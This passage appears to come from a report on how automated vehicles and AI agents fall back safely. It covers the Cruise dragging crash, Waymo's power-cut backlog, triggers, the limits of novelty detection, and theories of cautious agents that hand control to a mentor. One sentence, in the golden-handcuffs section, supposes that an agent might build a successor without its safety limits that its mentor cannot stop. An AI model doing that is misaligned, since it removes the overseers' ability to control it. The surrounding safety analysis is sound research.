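In its recall notice that November, Cruise said the software had wrongly classified the crash as a collision from the side. Pulling out of the lane is sensible after a glancing blow to a door, and would bring the car closer to Smith's expected condition, but with a person under the car any movement was harmful. The fallback treated the two situations alike because they looked the same in the data it relied on. Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay in place after such a crash.

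A ranking of stopping places must therefore require that reaching the better place does no harm. In this crash, a car that could only stop in its lane would have done less harm than one that could pull over. Smith's standard can accommodate this, because a person under the wheels is a feature of the road that should prevent the car from moving, but the driving system has to detect the person.

Cruise had suspended its driverless service across the United States in October, before the recall. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) includes the case and reports that the company did not at first fully disclose the dragging. Earlier disclosure could have let other companies check their own pull-over software for the same fault sooner.

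### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity. Cars run by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the cars sometimes request a person's confirmation before crossing, and so many did this at once that a backlog formed. Some waited so long that they added to the congestion.

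A backlog of this kind grows quickly. Tandon and colleagues mention one company with 70 remote operators on duty at any time. If each request takes an operator 30 seconds, the team can answer 140 requests a minute. On a normal day, with perhaps 20 requests a minute, nobody waits. If a power cut raises that to 200 a minute, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes it holds 600 requests, and the next car will wait more than four minutes for an answer. Requests may arrive even faster if the waiting cars block others that didn't need help.

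Remote confirmation works well if cars run into difficulties independently of one another. A power cut can put hundreds of them in the same difficulty at once. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, raised the possibility that the power cut had also cut the mobile networks that carry the requests, and noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. An operator might then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult for a system that handles each car separately.

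These cars may not have been in a minimal risk condition at all. Under ISO's description, a car that pauses and can still drive has not started the manoeuvre, so the formal fallback may never have begun in most of the jams. Smith argued that a system is arguably level 3 if its car simply pauses for remote help in a lane where a human driver would not pause. People stuck behind such a car would notice no difference between a pause and a fallback, so regulators have good reason to apply the same standard to both.

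During the outage, Waymo paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its service and was now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. It began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and promised to improve its emergency plans.

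The information about power cuts will help in the next power cut, but not if some other event, such as the city putting up an unfamiliar road sign everywhere overnight, makes many cars ask the operators for help at once. A general remedy would limit how many cars can wait for help in traffic at the same time, perhaps by having them park once the queue passes a certain length. The order to park had this effect, but people gave it only after the congestion had formed.

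### Emergency scenes and roadworks

On 8 July 2026 the American road safety agency wrote to the developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Some cars had driven straight into emergency scenes, or had not responded to flares, smoke or traffic cones. Others had blocked ambulances and firefighters. These are opposite failures, because a car that drives into a fire scene should have stopped sooner, while one that blocks an ambulance should have kept moving or stopped somewhere else.

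The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, rightly rejected the claim that emergency scenes were rare "edge cases". Fires and crashes happen every day in large cities, so a manufacturer that lists city streets in its operating domain has in effect listed emergency scenes too. The pattern is evidence that the cars handle a foreseeable condition badly, but it does not show how they would behave in an unforeseeable one.

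According to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), the obvious target of the letter was Waymo, which had driverless cars in 11 American cities. Waymo declined to comment. The agency had not yet opened a formal investigation into the issue.

Tandon and colleagues had published their study of such cases the month before. They collected incidents from news reports, official filings and a California legislative hearing, and attributed each to a weakness in perception, planning or control. In Austin, Texas, a robotaxi stopped in the road near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew until first responders steered it away. During severe weather in Austin, several cars pulled over as intended but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the traffic lanes of a neighbourhood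 with narrow streets and could not move.

Tandon and colleagues conclude that stopping reduces the risk of an immediate collision but may create other dangers, and that existing designs put the car's own risk ahead of its effect on everyone else. The Austin cases support this, but the full collection is weaker evidence. It has 11 entries, five of them from a single hearing and one about a delivery robot. In four, including the Cruise crash, the complaint is that a car moved when it should have stayed still or kept out. They acknowledge that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently and that their list is a small sample. The list doesn't include the number of stops that caused no trouble, so nobody can use it to calculate how often a stop does harm.

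They propose cars that can cooperate with people on the spot. Such a car would recognise a police officer's gestures, follow spoken instructions such as an order to pull over, and accept guidance from a remote operator. One experimental system correctly recognised almost 97 per cent of a traffic controller's gestures and took about 0.6 seconds per gesture, though only under controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures. Some commercial robotaxis already respond to traffic police.

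Obeying an officer's wave can protect a car against dangers its designers never considered, because an officer who waves it away from a burst gas main does not have to explain what is wrong. But the car has to decide whether the person waving has any authority, and keep working when smoke or rain hides the gesture. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do if the person who waves it through a red light is not a police officer. Tandon and colleagues recommend that the software estimate its confidence in both the gesture and the source before it acts.

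Roadworks have caused similar trouble. Waymo opened motorway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026, after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software correction, and the rides resumed in late July. On 5 November, three cars drove into a closed section of a motorway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California then barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's motorways (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo replied that the encounters in the closed section had caused no collisions or injuries, and paused motorway rides in every city it serves. On 20 November it issued another recall to address closed motorway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic by hand.

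Hogan recalls first seeing the police manoeuvre when he was new to driving in California. A patrol car with its lights on weaves across all the lanes to slow everybody down. He did not know what it was for, but he slowed down and stayed behind. The robotaxi lacked this kind of response, which does not depend on knowing the cause. A rule such as "do not overtake a police car with its lights on" would have covered this case, and a broader one, such as slowing down whenever the surrounding traffic behaves strangely, would cover more. However, a car that slows down for every oddity will itself hold up traffic.

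### What the rules require

California's new rules, adopted in April 2026, deal mostly with what happens once a car is in the way. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main duties. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them a way to override the car and move it by hand. Local emergency officials can declare an area closed to driverless cars, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. Companies must report cars that become immobilised, and the state can restrict a fleet's size and speed, as well as where and in what weather it operates. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

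The closure order suits unforeseen events because an official can issue it for any danger to the public, and the software needs only a boundary on a map. But it works only on cars that can still move and receive messages. If a car is stuck in front of a fire station, the override is more useful, as long as somebody nearby knows how to use it. Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders by the end of 2025.

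The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* writes the minimal risk condition into law, defining it much as J3016 does, as a stable and stopped condition. Under the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, a company must certify that its vehicles can reach this condition if a failure leaves the driving system unable to perform. The state began enforcing its requirements by June 2026 and has a public process for complaints, according to the Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

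The Texas certification applies to failures of the driving system. A system that works as its designers intended on a street they did not foresee has arguably not failed, so the duty to stop may not apply. The definition also sets no requirement for where the vehicle stops, which is the gap Smith complained of. A separate duty to comply with traffic law partly fills this gap, because stopping in a lane without good reason usually breaks that law.

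An older United Nations regulation, No. 157, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and need a driver ready to take over. If the driver ignores a request to take over for at least 10 seconds, the car has to slow down, normally by no more than 4 metres per second squared, and stop with its hazard lights on. The regulation leaves the driver to deal with what happens after the stop. The UN regulations of June 2026 cover systems without such a driver.

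US federal rules are at an earlier stage. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the agency has started to develop performance standards for automated vehicles and to draft its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017. The United States also has no common standard for the remote operators who answer requests from stranded cars. Senator Markey's office (2026) told the agency in March that companies' policies and qualifications for these operators vary widely.

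### What a stop takes for granted

To stop well, an automated vehicle needs a place that is empty, within reach and out of the way, and many roads have none. García García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues (2026), in *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles*, treat this as a problem for road engineers. They compare the hard shoulder with emergency refuge lanes and "safe harbours". They assess the capacity of the refuge lanes by experiment and of the harbours by analysis, and propose dimensions for different types of motorway and junction. They regard this as a first step, since the requirements will depend on how many automated vehicles are on the road and on the limits of their operating domains.

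Capacity is the right thing to worry about. A refuge with room for two cars is enough if cars break down independently, but a sudden fog bank could send every automated car on that stretch looking for a space. Kröger and Brettin make the same point about a whole fleet needing the road shoulder at once.

Other drivers also have to avoid the stopped car. In earlier work, Brettin and colleagues simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another car behind, and found this unsafe under their assumptions. Suppose both cars travel at 25 mph, the second is one second behind, and its driver takes one and a half seconds to react. If both brake equally hard, the gap is half a second, or about 5.6 metres, too short, and the second car hits the first. If the first car brakes half as hard as the second, there is no collision, which is one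 reason to prefer the safest stop to the quickest. A stationary car is more dangerous on a motorway. A driver at 30 metres per second with the same reaction time, braking at 6 m/s², needs about 120 metres to stop, against about 27 at 25 mph.

The risk of a stop increases with its duration. Kröger and Brettin cite a proposal to judge stops by how often they happen, how risky the position is, and how quickly somebody resolves them. Suppose a fleet makes 100 stops a day in traffic lanes, each lasting 5 minutes, and each minute carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash. The fleet can expect one crash every 200 days. If an emergency causes 1,000 stops in a day, each lasting 20 minutes, and the risk per minute stays the same, the expected number of crashes that day is 0.2, or 40 times the usual number.

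The vehicle also has to be able to stop. It needs working brakes, usually steering, and enough perception to find a clear place, and the driving system that provides these functions has just run into difficulty. Brettin and colleagues describe a car that reaches roadworks outside its operating domain, where a remote driver takes over. If the radio link fails halfway through, the remote driver cannot stop the car properly, and the driving system is in conditions it was not designed for. It might brake as hard as possible or hit a construction worker. The fallback therefore has its own operating domain, and an unlisted condition may be outside both that domain and the driving system's.

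They propose giving the car a separate system that does nothing except reach an adequate minimal risk condition, and permitting remote driving only where that system works. Kröger and Brettin similarly suggest that, in automated driving generally, a car should not drive where a stop would leave it in an unacceptable position, even if it could handle the driving. This would rule out some tunnels, long bridges and narrow streets, and robotaxi companies would lose customers there. But engineers can survey a route for stopping places before any car uses it, without having to guess why a car might need one. The survey can be out of date by the next morning, though, if a removal van or a row of skips fills the kerb, and a car will detect this only when it needs the space.

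## How a defence knows it is needed

Safety margins and inherent safety are always in place, so they cannot start too late. A thicker beam, for example, carries an unexpected load whether or not anyone has noticed it. Other defences, such as a car pulling over or a crew fetching a portable pump, start only after a trigger signals the need. The trigger can miss a real danger, and it can start the defence when nothing is wrong.

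Designers could avoid the need for triggers by leaving every defence switched on, but that often interferes too much with normal operation. The shuttle would be fairly safe on spilled diesel if it never drove faster than 3 metres per second, but each trip would take nearly four times as long.

### Thresholds

The simplest trigger compares one measurement with a fixed limit. When a sensor reading passes the limit, software starts the defence, usually after a short wait to rule out a glitch. A spacecraft's undervoltage response works this way.

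Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI-flown unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system checks the position, and an ordinary guidance system takes over if the aircraft strays. Neither uses machine learning, so engineers can verify both by established methods, and the protection doesn't depend on why the AI flew off course.

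The limit has to be set some distance before the danger. Suppose the aircraft flies at 20 metres per second, the software waits one second to confirm a reading, and the guidance system needs three seconds to turn the aircraft. The trigger then has to act at least 80 metres inside the boundary. A shorter wait reduces this distance but lets more glitches set off the trigger. Backup controllers that come with their own proofs use a similar calculation to decide when to take over.

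A threshold covers only the quantity someone chose to measure. A check on an aircraft's position, for example, does nothing to stop it from dropping its cargo on people below while it stays inside its airspace.

### Checks against the world model

A system with a proof of safety already has a world model, so software can check whether sensor readings fall within what the model allows. Ammann wants the tools from the Safeguarded AI programme to include this run-time monitoring as an extra layer of defence that alerts people to possible safety problems.

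The shuttle's model assumes that the brakes slow it by at least 6 metres per second every second. Each time the shuttle brakes, the software can measure the actual deceleration. If the figure is 3, the model is wrong about this street, the proof no longer applies, and the shuttle can slow to a crawl. Nobody has to write a separate rule for diesel, ice or worn pads, because the shuttle can respond whenever its sensors show that one of the model's assumptions is false.

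The more a model allows, the less often such a check will react. If the engineers had assumed braking of only 3, the monitor would not react at 4. This would be harmless, because the shuttle can stop within its 30-metre sensor range at 3 and the proof would cover the weaker braking. The check becomes useless only when the model allows so much that no reading could contradict it, and a proof based on such a model would establish very little.

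Some perception software makes the same comparison continuously. It predicts from its model what the sensors should report, then adjusts the model to reduce the error. Bloomfield and Rushby favour this approach partly because the prediction error gives continuous feedback on the model's accuracy. But prediction and observation can also match because both leave out the same thing, as in their example of the white truck against the clouds.

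Bloomfield and Rushby find a similar weakness in safety monitors that check a car's planned movements against the world model the driving software uses. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, the monitor's calculation leaves out the pedestrian too. Engineers can give the monitor its own sensors or perception software, but the car then has two models of the same street, and Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that engineers can manage the differences between them without false alarms.

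### Novelty scores

A novelty detector scores how far an input differs from the data on which a system was trained. Researchers call unfamiliar inputs "out-of-distribution". Engineers run the detector on a large set of familiar inputs and choose a cut-off score, for example one that only 1 in 100 of those inputs exceeds. In operation, any input that scores above the cut-off counts as novel.

An image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the features of similar pictures lie close together. One way to compute the score is to measure the distance from a new picture's features to the nearest cluster of familiar pictures. Another is to use the classifier's confidence in its best label and treat low confidence as a sign of novelty.

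*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses a third method, for robots that learn by imitation. The method trains a network to reproduce the outputs of a second network, which has fixed random weights, on observations from successful runs. The trained network makes larger errors on observations unlike those it was trained on, so the size of its error serves as the novelty score. Both networks work on the robot's internal representation of what its sensors detect, which makes the score more sensitive to differences that affect the robot's actions.

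Such robots can often cope with brief unfamiliar conditions, so the predictor looks for several unfamiliar observations in a row and for high uncertainty about the next action. Waiting for several observations avoids many false alarms but delays the reaction. If the shuttle's detector ran ten times a second and waited for ten unfamiliar images, the shuttle would travel 11 metres before it began to react.

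### Disagreement

Engineers can also run several models on the same input and start the defence when their answers differ too much. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby list how the car's software classified the pedestrian before the impact:

| Seconds before impact | Classification |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle |
| 5.2 | Other |
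| 4.2 | Vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other |
| 2.6 | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | Unknown |
| 1.2 | Bicycle |

Because the label kept changing, the software never correctly predicted the pedestrian's path. Bloomfield and Rushby blame a poor method of combining the sensor data. But the changes could also have served as a warning. A rule to brake whenever the label of an object ahead changes twice within two seconds would have started the braking 4.2 seconds before the impact. A car travelling at 40 mph with the shuttle's brakes and half-second delay stops in about 3.5 seconds. The rule would also make the car brake for many harmless objects, because labels change repeatedly in ordinary traffic.

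Disagreement fails as a trigger when all the models make the same mistake. If two models each miss 1 hazard in 10,000 and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same hazard only once in 100 million. But if a tenth of the hazards that defeat the first model also defeat the second, they will both miss 1 in 100,000, a thousand times as many. Bloomfield and Rushby think some scenes are hard to interpret, and doubt that any training set for the Cruise robotaxi would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels. They see no feasible way to show by testing that two models fail independently.

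### Acting only while a check succeeds

With the triggers described so far, the system keeps running until it receives a warning, so a broken sensor or a cut wire can be mistaken for the absence of danger. Designers can instead let the system act only while a check keeps succeeding.

Railway track circuits have long treated danger as the default. A signal shows clear only while an electric current flows through the rails of the section ahead. A train's wheels and axles short-circuit the rails, so the current no longer reaches the detector and the signal changes to danger. A flat battery, a cut cable or, usually, a broken rail has the same effect. This default protects against anything that stops the current from reaching the detector, but not against something that lets it through when a train is present. Rust or crushed leaves, for example, can insulate the wheels from the rails, and the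 signal then shows clear although the section is occupied.

In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose that vehicles and robots run a set of checks before each action. The system would confirm that its observations are recent, that its world model applies, that the evidence supports its estimate of the risk, and that a backup is available. A car waiting to turn left across traffic with a blocked view would not turn just because the road was most likely clear. It might creep forward for a better view, wait, or give up the turn. The proposal is a research direction that they have not yet tested. They also concede that adjusting the model's probabilities cannot account for a hazard the model is unable to represent.

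### Conditions that leave no trace

Suppose the diesel has spread into a clear film that the cameras cannot distinguish from dry road, and the shuttle has not yet braked on it.

| Trigger | Reading on the diesel, before the first braking |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Speed, light and weather are all within their limits |
| World-model check | The street looks as the model predicts |
| Novelty score | The picture resembles thousands of pictures of dry streets |
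| Disagreement | Every model reports a dry road |
| Reversed default | The check succeeds, unless it tests the grip |

A trigger is a rule that turns sensor readings into a decision about whether to start the defence. If the readings are the same with and without the diesel, the decision will be the same, so the trigger will start the defence on the diesel no more often than it gives false alarms on a dry street.

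The reversed default is a partial exception because its check can require evidence that the ordinary sensors do not supply. The shuttle needs braking of about 2.6 metres per second squared to stop from full speed within 30 metres. Its designers could require a short test at that strength every so often, and limit the shuttle to a crawl until a test succeeds. The test would reveal the loss of grip from the diesel even if nobody had thought of diesel. However, it checks grip only on the stretch tested, and a spill can begin a metre further on. Passengers would also dislike the tests. The designers still need a list of things to test, because they have to know that grip matters.

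### What novelty detectors cannot do

The diesel example has a mathematical counterpart. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that no novelty detector can beat chance against every kind of unfamiliar input, even if it uses a perfect description of the familiar data.

The reason is that a detector reduces a complicated input to one score, and many different inputs get the same score. Suppose the shuttle's cameras photograph 100 streets equally often, and the detector scores each picture by how probable it is, so all 100 pictures get the same score. If a fault freezes the camera on one of them, every frame still gets that score, and the detector will flag the frozen camera exactly as often as a working one. Engineers could add a check for repeated frames, which would catch this fault, but the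 theorem also applies to the new score, so there will be other faults it cannot detect.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers have to specify which unfamiliar inputs matter before anyone can say how good a detector is. This is awkward for a defence against unlisted conditions, because designers would again have to list what it should detect.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that if the same picture could come from either familiar or unfamiliar data, every detector will sometimes be wrong. But they did not think this overlap explained the best-known failures, in which models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than the photographs themselves. No collection of animals and vehicles would contain house numbers, however large it grew. The researchers therefore blamed errors in the models' estimates, which better models could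 reduce.

A second group, Fang, Li and colleagues, studied what a detector can learn. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends their 2022 conference paper. In their setting, an algorithm trains only on familiar examples but must work for a whole range of possible unfamiliar ones. The task is learnable if, as the number of training examples grows, the algorithm's detector approaches the best one available to it, at a rate that holds across the whole range. They proved that this is impossible when the range includes every case, because familiar and unfamiliar data may overlap. Under some conditions it is impossible even without overlap.

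They also found cases where a detector can learn to separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones, such as when the two clearly differ in both content and style. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, thought these results too pessimistic, given that detectors work reasonably well in practice. They let the number of examples needed vary from case to case, rather than requiring one number to be enough for every case. Several tasks that had been impossible to learn then became learnable. This is less encouraging for a safety engineer than for researchers, because the engineer has to know before the shuttle starts work whether it has enough examples.

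Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) made a more practical objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier learns only the features that help it tell its own categories apart. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance between features to look for pictures of dogs. Because the classifier had never needed to learn what separates a dog from a cat, the detector ranked a random dog as more novel than a random familiar picture only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

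Confidence scores fail in a different way, because a classifier can give a low score to a familiar but ambiguous picture and a high score to an unfamiliar one that happens to share a feature with one of its categories. Li and colleagues report that using larger models, more data or combinations of several models does not remove these problems.

They also tested how much a detector would gain from knowing what to look for. When they kept only the features that best separated the familiar images from one unfamiliar set, the distance score improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. In one model, the features that were best for one unfamiliar set made the detector worse at finding others, as we would expect from the theorem of Zhang and colleagues. Novelty detectors are useful against the kinds of change their designers tested, and probably against some others, but a good score on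 those tests is weak evidence that they will detect a condition nobody thought of.

### False alarms

Even if a trigger detects every real need for a defence, nearly all the times it starts the defence can be false alarms. Suppose the shuttle leaves its operating domain once in 10,000 hours of driving, and its trigger detects every exit but also gives one false alarm per 100 hours. In that time the trigger will start the defence 101 times, and 100 of those starts, about 99 per cent, will be false alarms.

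A trigger that makes ten checks a second and gives one false alarm in 100 hours would make one error in 3.6 million checks, which is accurate by most standards. Reducing the false alarms to a tenth would still leave ten for every real exit. Half the alarms would be real only if the trigger made one error in 360 million checks. The share of alarms that are real also falls as the shuttle gets safer, because real exits become rarer while the false alarm rate stays the same.

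Suppose each alarm goes to a remote operator who looks after one shuttle for 12 hours a day. The operator will get a false alarm about every eight days and a real one about every two years. After dozens of false alarms, the operator has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. People in this position tend to respond more slowly, confirm without looking closely, or ask for a less sensitive setting. Each of these saves effort on an ordinary day but makes them more likely to miss the real exit.

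An operator in charge of 100 shuttles would handle about a dozen alarms a day and stay in practice, but would have less time for each. Alarms can also arrive together, as the requests from Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut.

False alarms matter less if the response is automatic and does little harm. If, as assumed earlier, a car stopped in a traffic lane for five minutes has a 1 in 20,000 chance of a crash, the 100 false stops would cause 0.005 crashes in 10,000 hours. If one real exit in ten would otherwise end in a crash, the trigger prevents 0.1 crashes, 20 times as many as it causes, so it is worth having even though 99 per cent of its stops are unnecessary. But if only one exit in 1,000 would end in a crash, the trigger causes five times as many crashes as it prevents. Engineers can estimate how risky a stop is, but for unlisted conditions they have no data on how often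 an exit would end in a crash.

It therefore makes sense to pair a sensitive trigger with a mild response and keep the drastic response for stronger evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three layers that nuclear plants usually have. The control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes when the plant drifts towards the edge of its safe range, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if that intervention fails. The limitation system reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. The shuttle could likewise slow down on a weak signal and stop only on a strong one.

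### An agent that plans for the worst

Some theorists have tried to build the trigger into how an agent makes decisions. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that learns from rewards and can hand control to a mentor, either a person or a trusted program.

The agent starts with a large collection of possible world models, each weighted by how probable it is, and updates the weights from what it observes. Its designers choose a number β, such as 0.95. At each step the agent takes the most probable models until their weights add up to more than β. It rates each plan by the lowest reward the plan would earn in any of those models, and prefers the plan with the highest rating. If every plan is rated zero, it lets the mentor choose the action. It also does this at random, more often when the mentor seems likely to earn much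 more reward.

Cohen and Hutter proved that as β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent will never cause an event that has never happened, such as the shuttle driving through a closed level crossing, unless the mentor has caused it first. The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it.

The proof relies on a twin of the true world model that is identical until the event happens and gives no reward from then on. Before the event, the two models predict the same observations, so the twin's weight stays a fixed fraction of the true model's. If β is high enough, the twin is always among the models the agent considers. The worst-case reward for causing the event is then zero, so the agent chooses another plan or hands over.

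The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/(*cw*), where *w* is the weight the agent first gives to the true model and *c* is the twin's weight as a fraction of *w*. If *w* is 1 in 100 and *c* is 1 in 1,000, the bound falls to 1 per cent only when β reaches 0.9999999, and an agent with β that high considers some very improbable models.

Cohen and Hutter also proved that, despite its caution, the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of it handing over to the mentor falls towards zero, though they could not say how quickly.

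The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The true world model is somewhere in the agent's collection.
- The mentor does not cause the event.
- The agent has enough computing power to consider all these models, which is feasible only if they are very simple.
- A program of limited complexity could recognise the event from the agent's record of what it has observed and done.

Because of the last assumption, the agent would not avoid the invisible diesel. Its record is the same on the diesel as on a dry street, so "driving onto diesel" is not an event in the theorem's sense. The agent is protected against its own unprecedented actions, but much less against changes in its surroundings that it cannot observe.

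### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplified the trigger to a single number, the average future reward the agent expects. The agent hands over to a mentor whenever this number is −1 or less. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward as low as −*L* is possible. Once it is used to good rewards, it therefore sees little to gain from a novel plan and much to lose.

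If the agent assigns probability *p* to a disaster in which every later reward is −*L*, its expected reward is at most 1 − (*L* + 1)*p*. With *L* = 999, a *p* of 0.002 is enough to make it hand over.

They proved that the agent will not be the first to cause an event if *L* is at least 2 to the power *K* + *C*, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise the event and *C* is a constant. Events that are simple to describe are therefore the easiest to prevent. After an event first occurs, the agent keeps handing over until the event has happened often enough to be familiar.

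Each extra bit needed to describe an event doubles the *L* required, and the proven limit on how many steps the agent will spend handing over for safety grows in proportion to *L*. Ten more bits therefore raise the limit about a thousandfold. For an event that takes 100 bits, *L* has to exceed 10³⁰, and the limit is then more steps than any machine will run. The agent may hand over much less often than the limit allows, but nobody has proved that it will.

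The agent also hands over control at random to learn from its mentors. The probability of starting such a session falls from 1 in 10 at step 1,000 to 1 in 100 at step one million. This schedule let Ebtekar and Cohen show how fast the agent catches up with the best of several mentors, which the earlier work had not done.

No computer can run the agent exactly, so any practical version would be an approximation. The agent avoids good novelties along with bad ones, and if the mentors cannot achieve some superhuman result, the agent may never achieve it either. The mentor must know a safe action in whatever situation the agent has created, but need not recognise every dangerous one. A mentor who takes over the shuttle at full speed, 10 metres from a wall, has no safe action left. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and the mentor might be powerless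 to stop it.

### Learners that ask for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses the distance between situations instead of a collection of world models. At each step, the learner receives a description of its situation and either chooses an action or asks a mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The learner's score is its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, which is the product of the probabilities for the actions taken. The learner never finds out these probabilities and learns only what the mentor does.

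The main assumption is "local generalization", which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. The loss of safety is at most a fixed constant times the distance between the two situations. If the constant is 0.1 and the nearest situation with advice is 0.2 away, copying that advice lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 2 percentage points.

This is not enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the learner asks its mentor for help less and less often, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, even when the mentor never would. Their proof divides the situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. The learner never asks about most of them, so it has to guess and is often wrong. Each wrong guess adds a small risk, and the risks accumulate. After 5,000 mistakes that each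 carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the learner has less than a 1 per cent chance of having avoided catastrophe.

The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known family of rules that ordinary learning methods can handle. The learner's algorithm then has two parts. The first is a standard method that keeps mistakes rare. It gives each candidate rule a weight, occasionally asks the mentor at random, and reduces the weights of rules that gave the wrong action. The second part is the trigger, which keeps each mistake small. Before acting, the learner finds the nearest situation in which the mentor recommended the action it plans to take, and asks for help if that situation is too far from the current one.

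With this algorithm, the difference between the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's shrinks to zero as the run gets longer, and so does the share of steps on which the learner asks. But the speed depends heavily on *n*, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over *T* steps, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2), and the bound on the extra risk shrinks as *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 1). For a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, the results are:

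| Dimensions | Questions to the mentor | Extra risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 10 | About 720,000 | About 0.5 |

With ten dimensions, the learner may ask on nearly three-quarters of steps and still have a bound that guarantees almost nothing. These are worst cases, but a street scene has far more than ten dimensions unless someone finds a compact description of it.

Plaut and colleagues suggest that a novelty detector's score could replace the distance, but the method would then have the detector's weaknesses. It would also miss the diesel, because the learner's description of the street is the same whether the street is dry or covered in diesel. The distance is zero, so the learner will not ask its mentor for help. The theorem assumes that the mentor chooses from the same description, so the mentor would drive on too. The learner would then have done as well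 as its mentor, and the guarantee would hold even though the shuttle crashed. A human mentor on the pavement might smell the diesel, but could help only if the learner asked.

The first paper dealt only with avoiding catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to learners that must also earn rewards where some mistakes are permanent. Without help the task is hopeless, because an untried action could lead to lasting success or lasting ruin and the learner cannot tell which. With a mentor and local generalization, the learner's average shortfall against the mentor goes to zero over time, as does the rate at which it asks for help. The guarantee still weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows.

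These mentors all answer immediately and never tire, which real helpers cannot do. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) therefore removes the mentor and lets the learner abstain when an input looks unfamiliar. The learner starts with a rule that works well on familiar inputs and extends it cautiously to similar ones. Plaut proved that if every input is far from anything familiar, the learner has no safe way to find out where acting would help. The method also requires that abstaining be safe. A program that answers questions can usually decline one without harm, but a shuttle in moving traffic has to do something, even if it only brakes.

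## Independence from the event, and harm done by the defence itself

Suppose the shuttle's engineers fit a second set of brakes, with its own pipes, fluid and pads, which takes over if the first set fails. The second set would help if a pipe burst or a pad wore through, but not on the spilled diesel, because both sets slow the shuttle through the same four tyres. The diesel is a common cause, a single event that disables both the normal system and the defence meant to replace it.

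### Why multiplying failure rates misleads

If each set of brakes fails once in 1,000 demands, the chance that both fail on the same demand seems to be 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains, with examples from aviation, that regulators rely heavily on this kind of calculation. American rules allow a safety-critical part of an airliner to fail about once in a billion hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that a test of that length would take around 115,000 years. Multiplying the failure rates of separate parts avoids the need for such long tests. About 3,000 trouble-free trials are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that one set of brakes fails less than once in 1,000 demands, whereas showing directly that a pair fails less than once in a million takes about 3 million.

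The sum is correct only if the two sets are independent, meaning that a failure of one does not make a failure of the other more likely. The simplest correction is the beta-factor model, in which a share β of each component's failures comes from common causes. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, states the main assumption that a common cause disables every component in the group.

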